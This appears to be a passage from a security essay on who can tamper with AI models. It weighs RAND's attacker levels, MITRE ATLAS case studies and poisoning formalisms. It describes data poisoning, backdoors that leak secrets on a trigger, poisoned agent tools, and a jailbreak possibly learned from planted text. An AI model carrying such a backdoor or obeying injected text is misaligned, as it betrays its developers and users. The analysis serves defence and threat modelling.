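An attack with a score of 1 can still succeed. If each attempt has a 10% chance of working and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give an 88% chance that at least one works. Nevo and colleagues make the same point about repeated attempts without the arithmetic. Repeated attempts could matter a good deal for cheap attacks that many people can try.

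The scores are also less certain than a table of whole numbers suggests. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and the team based the scores on what it calls a conceptual "center of mass" of their opinions. The experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about states. On attacks specific to AI, they agreed mostly that nobody could be sure. The team marked the supply-chain row as one that could change very quickly. Nevo and colleagues suspect that the scores for the most capable attackers are too low, because most state operations never become public.

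### From scores to defences

RAND pairs the five capacity levels with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop an OC3 operation. The team first assigned defences against each attack to the lowest level at which the attacker scores above 1. Under this rule, a company has to start defending its machine-learning supply chain at SL2 and start defending against planted job candidates at SL4. The team then adjusted the lists of defences with the experts.

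SL1 is roughly what a company gets from modern cloud services and sensible settings. SL2 applies industry best practice everywhere and uses outside testers. SL3 cuts the number of people who can reach the weights, adds a programme against insider threats, and requires two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and puts critical protections into hardware, because the attacker may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found. SL5 requires eight layers and keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues judged that no company could reach SL5, which is itself defined only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations at that level.

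The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A company's claim to have reached SL4 is therefore better evidence of which measures it has adopted than of which attackers those measures would stop.

### The report covers theft only

RAND's study covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of model weights. It recognises that integrity matters but does not address it. It also leaves training-data poisoning off its list of attacks, because a thief is unlikely to need it. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of theft, but they limit what a reader can infer about tampering from the scores.

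RAND chose to focus on the weights partly because a company has more control over them than over its training data, which it often scrapes from public sources or buys from commercial suppliers. As a result, the study sets aside training data, the part of the process where outsiders can most easily add something of their own.

RAND also excludes openly released models, reasoning that securing particular copies is pointless once anyone can download the model. This is true for secrecy but not for tampering, because anyone who downloads a copy needs to know whether it matches the original.

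The list of attacks would also look different for a tamperer. Two of the 38, model extraction and model distillation, use a model's answers to work out its weights or imitate it, and cannot be used to change it. Bribery, stolen passwords and a compromised supplier could be used for theft or tampering, but the scores measure only progress towards theft. The 4 for supply-chain compromise at OC3, for example, is an estimate of whether the attack would bring a thief closer to the weights. A tamperer with the same access would still have to make a behaviour survive training and testing, and the experts did not estimate the chance of that.

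Some of RAND's SL3 defences against theft would also help against tampering, such as frequently comparing systems with a known good configuration and requiring more than one person to approve sensitive operations. Other defences depend on the stolen file being large. RAND assumes that a leading model takes up terabytes, so SL4 includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave. This doesn't stop an attacker from putting data in, and tampering can require very little data. The 250 documents that were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor come to less than two megabytes of text.

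### Insiders on a cumulative scale

RAND defines each level as having all the capacities of the levels below it. OC3 fits this definition badly because it combines ten criminals who have a million dollars and no access with a single insider, such as a senior researcher, who has far less money and expertise but significant access. The criminals have tools that the insider lacks, while the insider can open systems that the criminals might spend months trying to reach. For each attack, the OC3 score describes whichever kind of attacker is best at it, so the column as a whole may not match any real attacker. This probably accounts for some of the jump from 15 feasible attacks to 29.

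A similar difficulty arises at OC4. If OC4 includes everything at OC3, an ordinary state operation already has an insider's access. But RAND gives such an operation a 60% to 80% chance of winning over an employee and a 40% to 60% chance of getting its own candidate hired, neither of which the insider at OC3 needs to do.

For theft, this is untidy but does little harm, because both kinds of attacker must copy a very large file and get it out. The same measures hinder both: giving fewer people access to the weights, making them work through software that doesn't allow copying, and watching for unusual activity. Nevo and colleagues point out that defences against insiders also work against outsiders who have taken over an employee's account or computer. Restricting employees in this way is practical because most work with a model doesn't require free access to the full weights.

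Tampering is harder to restrict, since changing data and code is an ordinary part of training a model. Someone whose job is to supply training examples can submit a poisoned batch by the same route as a good one. This insider already has the access the criminals want, which a million dollars may not be enough to get. One person on a post-training team, with no budget, may be better placed to plant a backdoor than 100 state employees who have not yet gained access.

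Public web text causes the opposite problem, because a hobbyist and an intelligence service have the same kind of access to it, although the service can publish far more. Budget still matters when an attack needs a lot of poisoned data. But in both cases, a defender can infer little from an attacker's level about which part of the process that attacker can change, which is what the defender would want to know first.

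The scale also doesn't account for skill in machine learning. The three lower definitions specify expertise in information security, and the upper two add intelligence gathering and physical operations. A state could hire people who know how to make a hidden behaviour last, but the definition of OC4 doesn't imply that it has, and a disgruntled researcher at OC3 may already have the skill.

Nevo and colleagues recognise that OC3 mixes insiders with criminals. They group the two because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures needed overlap only in part. Their list for SL3 includes both sets of measures. On this view, the scale reflects how much a defender has to invest and need not rank the attackers.

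That is a reasonable answer for theft. For tampering, it depends on how the cost of keeping criminals out of the training systems compares with the cost of catching a trusted colleague who writes bad data. The study did not compare these costs, and they could easily differ. Keeping criminals out takes conventional security done very well. Catching the colleague takes a second person to check what goes into training, and tests that can find hidden behaviour. Existing tests often miss such behaviour, so a company might spend as much on catching insiders as on keeping criminals out and get less protection.

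Nevo and colleagues also advise readers to find the category that best fits an operation and to adapt their defences where the threat differs from that category. A defender worried about tampering could split OC3 in two and record which data, code or weights each attacker can change. That would improve the scale, but experts would have to score the attacks again with tampering as the goal, and a single number would no longer be enough to describe an attacker, which is the scale's main convenience.

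### The 2026 extension to algorithmic insights

RAND has since extended the framework from weights to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better, such as an unpublished training method. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) considers how to protect these and uses the same five capacity levels. Twenty experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely, judged whether each attack was feasible. The team converted their yes-or-no answers to the five-point scale.

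The new list has 44 attacks in the same nine categories. Six are new, most of them added because an insight can be very small. A thief needs to move terabytes to steal a model, but someone could give away an important idea in a conversation at a party. The new attacks include drawing secrets out of researchers in casual talk, reading screens over their shoulders, and learning what former employees remember.

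Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that several attacks were feasible at every level, even OC1, including those using exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and compromised software suppliers. They attribute this mainly to defenders' human and organisational mistakes, which take little skill to exploit. Attacks through the software supply chain, including poisoned open-source machine-learning components, scored highly at all levels. In 2024 the nearest equivalent scored 1 for an amateur and 2 for a lone professional.

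The two sets of scores don't establish that such attacks have become easier, because the experts, the rating method and the thing to be stolen all changed. Still, the later result is a reason not to rely on the low scores of 2024. It also matters for tampering, since an outsider can use a poisoned component to put something inside a developer's systems.

The extension is still about confidentiality, and it covers integrity, including data poisoning, only where a loss of integrity could expose a secret. One of the six new attacks is to poison a model so that, when a trigger appears, it copies secret insights to a less secure place or hides them in its output. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this attack very sophisticated and report that security staff at leading AI companies worry about it. Their example is *Sleeper Agents*, but that experiment did not steal anything, so it supports only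 the claim that a hidden behaviour can survive safety training.

RAND's position has shifted a little. In 2024 it left out poisoning because a thief was unlikely to use it, but in 2026 it listed a way a thief might. The framework still would not cover a backdoor that sabotaged a customer's code and leaked nothing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do mention a case of this kind in their discussion of secrets that leak through coding assistants. In 2021, Schuster and colleagues showed that planted training files could make a code-completion model suggest insecure code.

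They also recognise that attacking machine-learning software may take less skill at finding security flaws and more knowledge of machine learning. The capacity levels omit that knowledge, but the definitions did not change to include it.

The main defence they recommend is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secret work so that few people know all of it. This could either reduce or increase the risk of tampering. An insider who can reach only one project can damage only that project, but fewer colleagues will see the data the insider writes and have a chance to notice a crude backdoor. A company that adopts these measures to protect its secrets would do well to check that somebody still reviews each compartment's training data.

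The extension excludes general, public machine-learning knowledge unless a company has built it into something proprietary, so it does not cover a published construction method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that the value of a stolen insight depends on the holder's computing power, data and talent, and the same is presumably true of a published method.

### How companies use the levels

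Companies seem to have adopted RAND's security levels more readily than its grades of attacker. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected descriptions of attackers from twelve developers' safety policies as of April 2026, covering misuse involving cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Most of the policies that describe attackers at all use loose terms such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". Only Google DeepMind's names a RAND capacity level. In its September 2025 policy, Google DeepMind argued that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons of mass destruction were unlikely to pose a theft threat at the level of OC3 groups.

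Google has since raised its standard for the risk of misuse to "Security Level 2+", according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an article on the April 2026 update. This is RAND's SL2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. SL2 itself makes no provision for insiders, even though Nevo and colleagues call them one of the biggest risks at that level. The attackers this adds protection against are roughly those of OC3, so Google has in effect adapted RAND's categories, as RAND advised.

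Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also extends the purpose of these defences beyond preventing theft to preventing "unauthorized modification" of weights. That would cover someone who edits the weights or swaps in a different model. It less clearly covers poisoning, in which the developer changes the weights in an authorised training run, using data that someone else has corrupted.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force from July refers to SL4 at two thresholds, when a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons and when a model could automate AI research or greatly speed it up. At both, Anthropic recommends that developers make it unlikely that even well-resourced attackers could cause a catastrophe by stealing or modifying a model. It expects this to require security roughly in line with SL4.

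This is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it alone. Under its earlier, stricter policy, the company had committed to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because a company that acted alone might fall behind.

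Anthropic also extends SL4 beyond what RAND examined. Nevo and colleagues chose the SL4 measures to stop states from stealing weights, and did not ask whether the same measures would stop states from altering a model. Isolated systems and strict checks on suppliers should help prevent both, but they don't protect against poisoned web pages.

At the research-automation threshold, Anthropic departs from RAND's grouping by making protection against malicious employees a separate requirement from protection against outside attackers. It recommends controls that would bind even the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff, and that take account of unauthorised changes to models. RAND's example of an insider is a senior member of the research team, who would probably find it harder to get around the controls than a chief executive would.

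Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical work on developing its models and to have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders. The AI would also look for training data or processes that conflict with the published document describing how Anthropic's models should behave. Of the measures in these company policies, this comes closest to a defence against poisoned training, but Anthropic does not tie it to a RAND level.

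## What does MITRE ATLAS record, and how much real tampering does it show?

MITRE ATLAS catalogues what people have done to AI systems, whereas RAND's scores are experts' estimates of what attackers could do. ATLAS therefore offers evidence on whether anyone has deliberately tampered with a model in the real world, a question RAND's five levels leave open. It records many demonstrations by researchers and some real cases of malicious code in AI software and model files, but very little evidence of anyone secretly changing how a widely used model behaves.

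### How MITRE built the catalogue

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how attackers behave inside ordinary computer networks. In both, a tactic is something the attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or staying there. A technique is a way of achieving it, and many techniques have sub-techniques. Mitigations are defences, and case studies describe particular attacks. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security training company CyberDefenders, explains that each case study lists the attacker's techniques in sequence, so a defender can ask which steps they would have noticed.

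Release 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics and 37 mitigations. MITRE (2021) launched the catalogue with 13 case studies and 30 techniques. By September 2025 it had 33 case studies and 66 techniques, and in release 2026.05, from May, CyberDefenders counted 57 case studies and about 101 techniques, or 170 with sub-techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits a joint project with 16 companies for more than 20 of the case studies. Part of the growth therefore comes from more people looking for attacks, so it doesn't show how fast attacks are increasing.

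Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK and two are specific to AI. One of those two, AI Model Access, covers four ways to reach a model: sending it queries through an interface, using a product built on it, changing the physical surroundings where its data comes from, and having complete knowledge of its internals. It does not cover the ability to change the training data on a company's servers, the training code or the weights, which many tamperers need. MITRE mentions write access elsewhere, for example as something an attacker may gain with a stolen password.

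The other AI-specific tactic, AI Attack Staging, covers preparation. An attacker may train a stand-in for the target model to practise on, poison the target itself, or check that an attack works before using it. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this offline, which makes it hard to prevent.

### The maturity grades

In September 2025 MITRE added a field called technique maturity, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. It has three grades:

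- Feasible: "shown to work in a research or academic setting".
- Demonstrated: "effective in a red team exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system". A red team is a group that attacks a system with permission, to test it.
- Realized: "used by a threat actor in a real-world incident" that targeted an AI-enabled system.

ATLAS's grades come closer than anything else in the frameworks to measuring how far a technique has moved from research into use. Neither RAND's scores nor academic threat models record whether anyone has used a technique outside the laboratory. The grades for the main tampering entries in release 2026.07 are as follows.

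| Entry | What the attacker does | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Training data poisoning | Adds, removes or alters training data, labels or feedback | Realized |
| Publishing poisoned datasets | Puts a poisoned dataset where others will download it | Demonstrated |
| Publishing poisoned models | Does the same with an altered model or model file | Realized |
| Manipulating a model: poisoning | Changes the weights, directly or through training | Demonstrated |
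| Manipulating a model: architecture | Adds or removes parts of the network | Demonstrated |
| Manipulating a model: prompt construction | Changes the templates or built-in instructions packaged with the weights | Demonstrated |
| Manipulating a model: malware | Hides ordinary malicious code in the model file | Realized |
| Supply-chain compromise: software, data or model | Compromises a component that the victim takes from elsewhere | Realized for all three |
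| Supply-chain compromise: container registry | Overwrites packaged software in the victim's own store | Demonstrated |
| Supply-chain compromise: hardware | Interferes with the chips or devices | Feasible |
| Inserting a backdoor trigger | Places the trigger in the model's input | Demonstrated |

The table may overstate how many kinds of tampering attackers have already used, because its entries combine changes to a model's behaviour with ordinary malware, and much of the real use may be malware. MITRE grades "Manipulate AI Model" as realized overall, but only one of its four sub-techniques has that grade, and that one is malware. The other three, which change what the model does, are graded as demonstrated.

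The entry for publishing poisoned models has the same problem, because it covers both weights that produce bad behaviour and files that run malicious code. One incident of either kind would be enough for the top grade. The supply-chain entries for data and models also include conventional malware.

Training data poisoning is more clearly about behaviour, but the category is very broad. The earlier version of MITRE's entry, *Poison Training Data*, centred on planting a weakness that a trigger activates later. The July 2026 rewrite also covers biased behaviour, worse performance and manipulated feedback, so it now includes both a crowd that teaches a chatbot to be rude and a spy who plants a backdoor. The trigger has its own entry, which is still rated "demonstrated". MITRE lists that entry only under predictive AI (models that classify or forecast), not under the generative models that most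 people now worry about.

The prompt-construction entry, new in this release, describes a simple way to change a model's behaviour without altering its weights. Some model files also contain templates and instructions that the software running the model inserts into every conversation, and an attacker can edit these. A developer who compares only the weights with an approved copy would miss the edit, but a checksum of the whole file would reveal it.

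MITRE also grades the ways attackers learn from published research. It grades using journals and conference papers as only "feasible", and developing one's own attack on an AI system, which may mean implementing a published idea, as "demonstrated". It grades obtaining existing attack code as "realized" and warns that attackers can repurpose research libraries for attacks. However, this last category also includes tools not designed to attack AI, so the grade doesn't establish that an attacker has used code from a research paper.

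### Demonstrations and incidents

MITRE labels each case study as an exercise or an incident. Of the 30 oldest, which cover events from 2016 to 2024, 23 are exercises and seven are incidents. CyberDefenders' description of the case studies as real attacks on real systems fits most of these 30 only if attacks by researchers count. In one exercise that was hardly an attack, researchers at Brown University rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-2 from public information before the company had released the full model.

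Five of the exercises involve tampering with models or training data. In 2021, researchers showed they could plant backdoors in models inside mobile apps, and found 54 vulnerable Android apps, including some for face authentication and financial services. In 2023, the company Mithril Security altered an open-source language model so that it gave one false fact, and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The same year, a researcher who goes by threlfall_hax set up Hugging Face accounts in the names of real organisations. Employees mistook them for official accounts and asked to join, so the researcher could replace any models they uploaded.

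The other two exercises are about access on a larger scale. The security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private stores of packaged software exposed on the internet, holding over 1,000 different AI models. About 70% of the stores let strangers write to them. A team from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere studied ten large training datasets that are lists of web addresses. Some of the domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and put new content at those addresses. For each dataset, enough domains were for sale to make poisoning possible.

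These exercises are good evidence that outsiders can get write access to models and data, sometimes for the price of a few web domains, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could do anything useful with that access. None of the five case studies describes a victim relying on a model whose behaviour the researchers had changed.

Most of the seven incidents are not tampering either. In two, fraudsters fooled face-recognition systems. A pair took $77 million in one case, and a man in a wig took at least $3.4 million in the other. In a third, intruders took over exposed clusters of computers running Ray, a program for large AI workloads, and used their computing power. In a fourth, security researchers found that anyone could register for access to the private code of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, and that the code contained keys to its cloud storage. MITRE notes that a bad actor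 with access to the training data could have caused misclassifications, but the researchers did not do this. MITRE still classifies the case as an incident, so the label doesn't always mean that someone had bad intentions.

The three remaining incidents are closer to tampering. In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a program that many developers use to train models. For five days, people who installed the pre-release version of PyTorch got the malicious package. This let the attacker run code on machines where developers build models. The code stole sensitive information, but the case study does not record any change to a model.

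The VirusTotal case, from 2020, looks like an attempt to plant misleading samples in the data used to train malware detectors. Someone made many variants of one ransomware family with a program that rewrites code, then submitted them to VirusTotal, a site where security companies share malware samples. Some variants did not run, but systems still classified them as the same ransomware. A detector trained on them might flag harmless files as ransomware. The case study does not identify any detector that did, and nobody has named the person responsible.

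The remaining incident is Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users of the forum 4chan organised a campaign to send it abuse, and it began to abuse other people. Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours. Tay is the only one of the seven incidents in which outsiders clearly changed what a deployed model did. The attackers needed no money, no machine-learning skill and no access beyond a Twitter account, because the system trained itself on whatever they wrote. Today's language models don't usually learn from strangers so directly, so Tay is a poor guide to who could tamper with one. It may still be enough on its own to justify the realized grade for training data poisoning.

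### Malicious model files and poisoned tools

Attackers have used model files to carry malicious code. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded them. The site's scanner missed them because the files were broken and it could not read them to the end. MITRE now advises defenders to use scanners that can read corrupt model files. These are real attacks through the AI supply chain, but they use the model only to deliver malware. They require only the skill of an ordinary malware author, and a user who loaded the file safely would have nothing to fear from the model's answers.

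People also openly publish models with deliberately altered behaviour on Hugging Face. MITRE describes "uncensored" versions of open-weight models, whose makers have removed the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Users know about the change and download the models because of it. These models show that altering a model's behaviour and finding people to use it are both routine. A covert attacker would also need to hide the change and make the model attractive to somebody worth attacking.

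A newer type of attack poisons the tools that an AI agent uses, such as a program for sending email, rather than the model itself. The poisoned tool sends the agent's message but also forwards a copy to the attacker. MITRE grades this attack as realized and warns that the sites where people share such tools are largely unregulated. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE analysed incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can work without constant human oversight, to find the techniques that attackers most depend on.

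Poisoned tools fall outside tampering as defined here, since the model still behaves as its developer intended, but attackers can use them for some of the same goals. An attacker who wants to steal a company's email through its AI agent can publish a poisoned tool today, using ordinary programming. Planting a backdoor in the agent's model would take far more work and might not survive the developer's post-training. This may be partly why real cases of such backdoors are so hard to find.

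### Did planted text backdoor DeepSeek R1?

The best-known claim of a successful attack through public training data comes from Banerjee and Aarne, who say DeepSeek R1 learned a way around its safety rules from text that Pliny the Liberator had planted in public code repositories. If they are right, this is a confirmed change to a deployed model's behaviour and a far more relevant case than Tay.

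The cited evidence is an account that Pliny co-wrote. Pliny is well placed to know what text went online and when, but an outsider can't see what happened inside DeepSeek. Anyone can observe that certain words make the model drop its safety rules, but showing that a backdoor was planted through training requires ruling out several other explanations.

The simplest explanation is that the chat service looked the text up. A chatbot with web search can find a page and follow the instructions on it, even if the model never trained on that page. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and it stops working when search is off. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone can run the model offline and see whether the effect remains.

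The words might also have worked on R1 without the planted text. Pliny is known for writing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, and MITRE notes that people publish jailbreaks known to work on various classes of models. To test this possibility, someone could try the same words on a comparable model whose training data predates the planted text. If they work there too, R1 did not need to learn anything from the planted text.

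R1 may also have learned the jailbreak from somewhere other than the repositories where Pliny put it, since people copy and discuss popular jailbreaks all over the web. Banerjee says something similar happened with Grok 4 and Pliny's posts on X. If it happened with R1, public text would have changed the model, but no deliberate attempt to change it would have succeeded. DeepSeek has not published R1's training data, so outsiders cannot trace the source.

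The claim is plausible, because crude backdoors need little text in laboratory experiments. For now, it counts as an attempt to seed training data that may have succeeded, not as a confirmed change to a model's behaviour. Even if confirmed, it might not be graded as realized, because that grade requires a threat actor and Pliny is a security researcher who publicises the results.

The Pravda network's millions of articles belong in the same group, though the evidence that they had any effect is weaker. Of the two cases, Pravda is closer to what defenders fear, because a state-aligned propaganda operation has a motive to keep going and no reason to announce that it has succeeded.

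### Acts without actors

Zhang criticises ATT&CK and ATLAS for being organised around observed behaviour and built retrospectively, and argues that developers should describe potential attackers in advance. The criticism fits ATT&CK better than ATLAS, which includes some attacks that have only been shown to work in academic experiments. But Zhang's criticism of what ATLAS omits is fair, because its entries describe attacks without giving defenders any way to work out who could carry them out.

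The case studies do have a field for the actor, which MITRE fills in with free text. For three of the seven incidents discussed above, it reads "Unknown". The other four entries are two individuals, one individual, 4chan users, and the security researchers who found the Clearview flaw. No entry lists an intelligence service or a named criminal gang. ATT&CK, by contrast, has separate entries for groups and for campaigns. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for its October release include new campaigns on attacks against US water utilities and on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. A defender can look up a known group in ATT&CK and see how it works. ATLAS has too few incidents and too many unknown attackers to offer that yet.

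MITRE never meant ATLAS to grade attackers. In its July 2026 advice on setting up an AI red team, MITRE tells the team to write its own threat model first, defining the adversary's "objectives, access, knowledge, capabilities, resources, and constraints", and then to use ATLAS to choose techniques for that adversary.

I think that is a reasonable division of labour, but it limits what anyone can infer from a maturity grade.

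"Realized" means that somebody has carried out the attack, whether an intelligence service or a crowd of forum users. A defender who prepared only for the people who attacked Tay would not be ready for an insider on a post-training team.

### Attacks that nobody noticed

Any record of incidents contains only the attacks that someone noticed and made public. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a security vendor's guide, checked analyst and survey sources and found no figure for how often data poisoning happens.

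Suppose we expect λ attacks over some period, and each happens independently and has a chance d of becoming public. The chance that the record is empty is then e^(−λd), which stays above 5% until λ reaches about 3/d. If half of all attacks become public, an empty record is good evidence against an expected number above six. If only one in a hundred does, the threshold is about 300, and the record would be empty about 61% of the time even with 50 expected attacks. Nobody knows d for backdoors in language models, so we can't tell from the lack of confirmed cases whether such attacks are rare.

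Some attacks are also much more likely to be discovered than others. Tay's abuse was public, and Microsoft acted within a day. PyTorch announced its malicious package after five days. The intrusions into Ray clusters continued for at least seven months, even though the intruders were using other people's expensive computers. A backdoor with an obscure trigger uses no extra resources and has no visible effect until the trigger appears. Even then, the result may look like an ordinary mistake, such as a security hole in code. A company that found a backdoor might also prefer not to disclose it.

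Malware in a model file is easier to find than a change in the model's behaviour, because a scanner can search the file for commands that don't belong in a model. This could explain much of why the case studies include many malicious files but few changes in behaviour. Attackers probably also prefer malware because it is easier to use, but the case studies don't show how much each factor contributes.

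None of this is evidence that hidden backdoors are common. The laboratory results suggest that useful ones are hard to plant from outside, and most criminals have easier ways to make money. But it does affect how defenders should use the grades. Cunningham and Dotter describe a new filter on the ATLAS website that sorts techniques by maturity, so users can prioritise mature threats over emerging ones or the reverse. This works well for attacks that victims notice. A company that used it to put malware first and backdoors last would be ranking them partly by how easy they are to detect, and would give the least attention to the attacks it was least likely to discover on its own.

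## What do white-box and black-box mean when the target is training?

White-box and black-box describe how much an attacker knows about a model, but tampering depends mainly on write access. Researchers first used the labels for attacks on finished models, where they work fairly well, and later applied them to attacks on training, where they can mislead. MITRE sensibly tells red teams to state an attacker's knowledge and access separately, but the field's usual terms don't distinguish the two.

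### Attacks on finished models

Adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI models, started with simple models that had one job. As Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recall in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, attackers wanted a spam filter to pass a junk message or an image classifier to mislabel a picture, and researchers measured success by counting the model's mistakes. They also limited what the attacker could do, typically allowing each pixel to change by at most 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255. Under what *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) calls the "standard" threat model, a model is robust if it still classifies a certain percentage of altered test examples correctly.

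The attacker in this set-up does not interfere with training. Every attacker has the same goal and may make the same small changes, so the main difference between them is knowledge, and the labels indicate how much each one has.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system. For example, someone with an image classifier's weights can compute its gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel affects the model's error, and then alter the pixels with the largest effect.

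In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works but can usually send it inputs and read the outputs. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) analyses a 2021 contest of this kind, in which teams had to disguise ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors. They could submit any page and got back only a probability that it was phishing. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

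Grey-box attacks are everything in between. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a commercial malware detector whose design is public. The attacker also knows some of the features the detector checks, but not the company's private training data or its undisclosed features, such as reputation scores. Such an attacker usually trains a stand-in model, develops the attack on it, and hopes the attack also works on the real one.

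### Why testers assume that the attacker knows the system

Much research assumes a white-box attacker, even though most real attackers know little about their target. The reasoning comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and a defender who relies on a secret design may not find out. Security engineers now call his rule Kerckhoffs's principle and apply it well beyond ciphers.

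Machine learning research also supports the principle. Some early defences made the gradient useless to an attacker, so the standard attacks failed and the defences appeared strong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) introduced attacks designed to work around this, and they got past seven of the nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. The models had been as vulnerable as before, but the standard attacks had not revealed it.

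Kerckhoffs's principle covers what the enemy knows about a cipher, not whether the enemy can rewrite it. Someone who applies it to training should assume that the attacker knows the developer's filters and the make-up of the data, and decide separately what the attacker can change.

### NIST's taxonomy

The most careful attempt to separate the two is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2 E2025. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

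They list three goals for attacks on predictive AI. An availability breakdown stops people from using the system reliably. An integrity violation makes the system produce the outputs the attacker wants. A privacy compromise leaks information about the training data or the model. For generative AI, they add misuse, where someone gets around a model's safeguards. Their idea of an integrity violation is broader than tampering because it includes fooling an unaltered model with a doctored input.

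Their six capabilities for predictive AI mostly describe what the attacker can change:

| Capability | What it means | How it could matter to a tamperer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Inserting or altering some of the training examples | Posting poisoned text that a developer later scrapes |
| Model control | Changing the model's weights | Replacing a saved copy of the model |
| Source code control | Changing the training code or a library it uses | Compromising an open-source component |
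| Testing data control | Altering the inputs to a finished model | Putting a trigger in front of the model |
| Query access | Sending inputs and reading outputs | Checking whether a backdoor has worked |
| Label limit | A restriction: the attacker cannot choose the labels on training examples | Submitting files that somebody else will label |

Vassilev and colleagues treat knowledge as a separate dimension and point out that attackers who cannot modify the data, code or weights may still gain a lot from seeing them. The layout of their document also suggests that the box labels are useful for attacks on finished predictive models, which they divide into white-box and black-box. They divide poisoning by its effect and by what the attacker alters. Their classification of attacks on generative AI has headings for stage, goals and capabilities, but not for knowledge.

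The list of capabilities is a better starting point for grading tamperers than the labels are, but it leaves out quantity. Someone who can place ten documents in a training set has training data control, and so does someone who can place half a million.

Backdoor attacks usually require control of both training and testing data, since the attacker has to plant the trigger and later present it. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, say that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature with this requirement, but that claim also needs an exception for the "semantic" backdoors that Reese and colleagues describe in image models. The trigger in these is something that already occurs in pictures, such as a red car. The attacker mislabels some training images that contain one and never has to alter an input. The computer-operating agents that misbehaved on seeing ordinary text are the equivalent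 for language models.

### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Data poisoning can be stated formally as a choice of examples. The attacker picks a set P of poisoned examples to

maximise G(θ), where θ = A(D ∪ P) and |P| ≤ k.

The attacker may add at most k examples to the clean data, and the developer trains on everything together. The attacker wants the resulting model to score as high as possible on the attacker's own objective.

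| Symbol | Meaning | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| P | The poisoned examples | All of them, but not which ones the developer keeps |
| k | The largest number of examples the attacker can add | The attacker's own budget |
| D | The clean training data | Parts of the public web, but not which pages the developer chose, and almost none of the private data |
| D ∪ P | The clean and poisoned examples pooled together | Neither the full set nor the proportion of poison in it |
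| A | The whole training procedure, including filters and post-training | Whatever the developer publishes |
| θ | The weights that training produces | Everything if the developer releases them, otherwise nothing |
| G | A score for how well the model serves the attacker | The attacker defines it, and can estimate it by querying the released model |

For a backdoor, G could be the share of trigger-containing prompts that make the model misbehave. An attacker who wants to stay hidden also needs the model to work normally the rest of the time. Suciu and colleagues measure this by dividing the poisoned model's performance by the clean model's. In their attack on an image classifier, the ratio averaged 0.97, equivalent to accuracy falling from 78% to about 76%.

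An outsider cannot calculate G(θ) for any choice of P, because that would require running the developer's procedure on the developer's data. The outsider can at best guess the procedure, collect similar data, and choose the poison that does best on the resulting stand-in. The attack then works only to the extent that the stand-in resembles the developer's actual training. The outsider can measure the true result only after the developer releases the model, perhaps months later. If the attack has failed, the outsider won't know whether a filter removed the poison or post-training undid its effect. An insider who can see D and run A can calculate G(θ) without waiting for the release, and can find out why an attack failed.

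Even an attacker with full knowledge could not easily solve the problem exactly. Each candidate for P needs its own training run, so nobody can try many of them on a large model. Researchers generally write one plausible kind of poison and vary the amount, as in the experiment where 250 documents were enough. Since the attacker in the formula gets the best possible P, a success with one kind of poison puts an upper limit on the number of examples needed in that setting, and a better-designed poison might need fewer. A failure shows only that the poison tested was too weak.

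That experiment also suggests that a crude attack requires little knowledge, since an attacker would not have needed to know the model's size or how much clean text the developer had collected.

### Knowledge is not write access

Several kinds of people could try to interfere with a language model, and their knowledge does not line up with what they can change:

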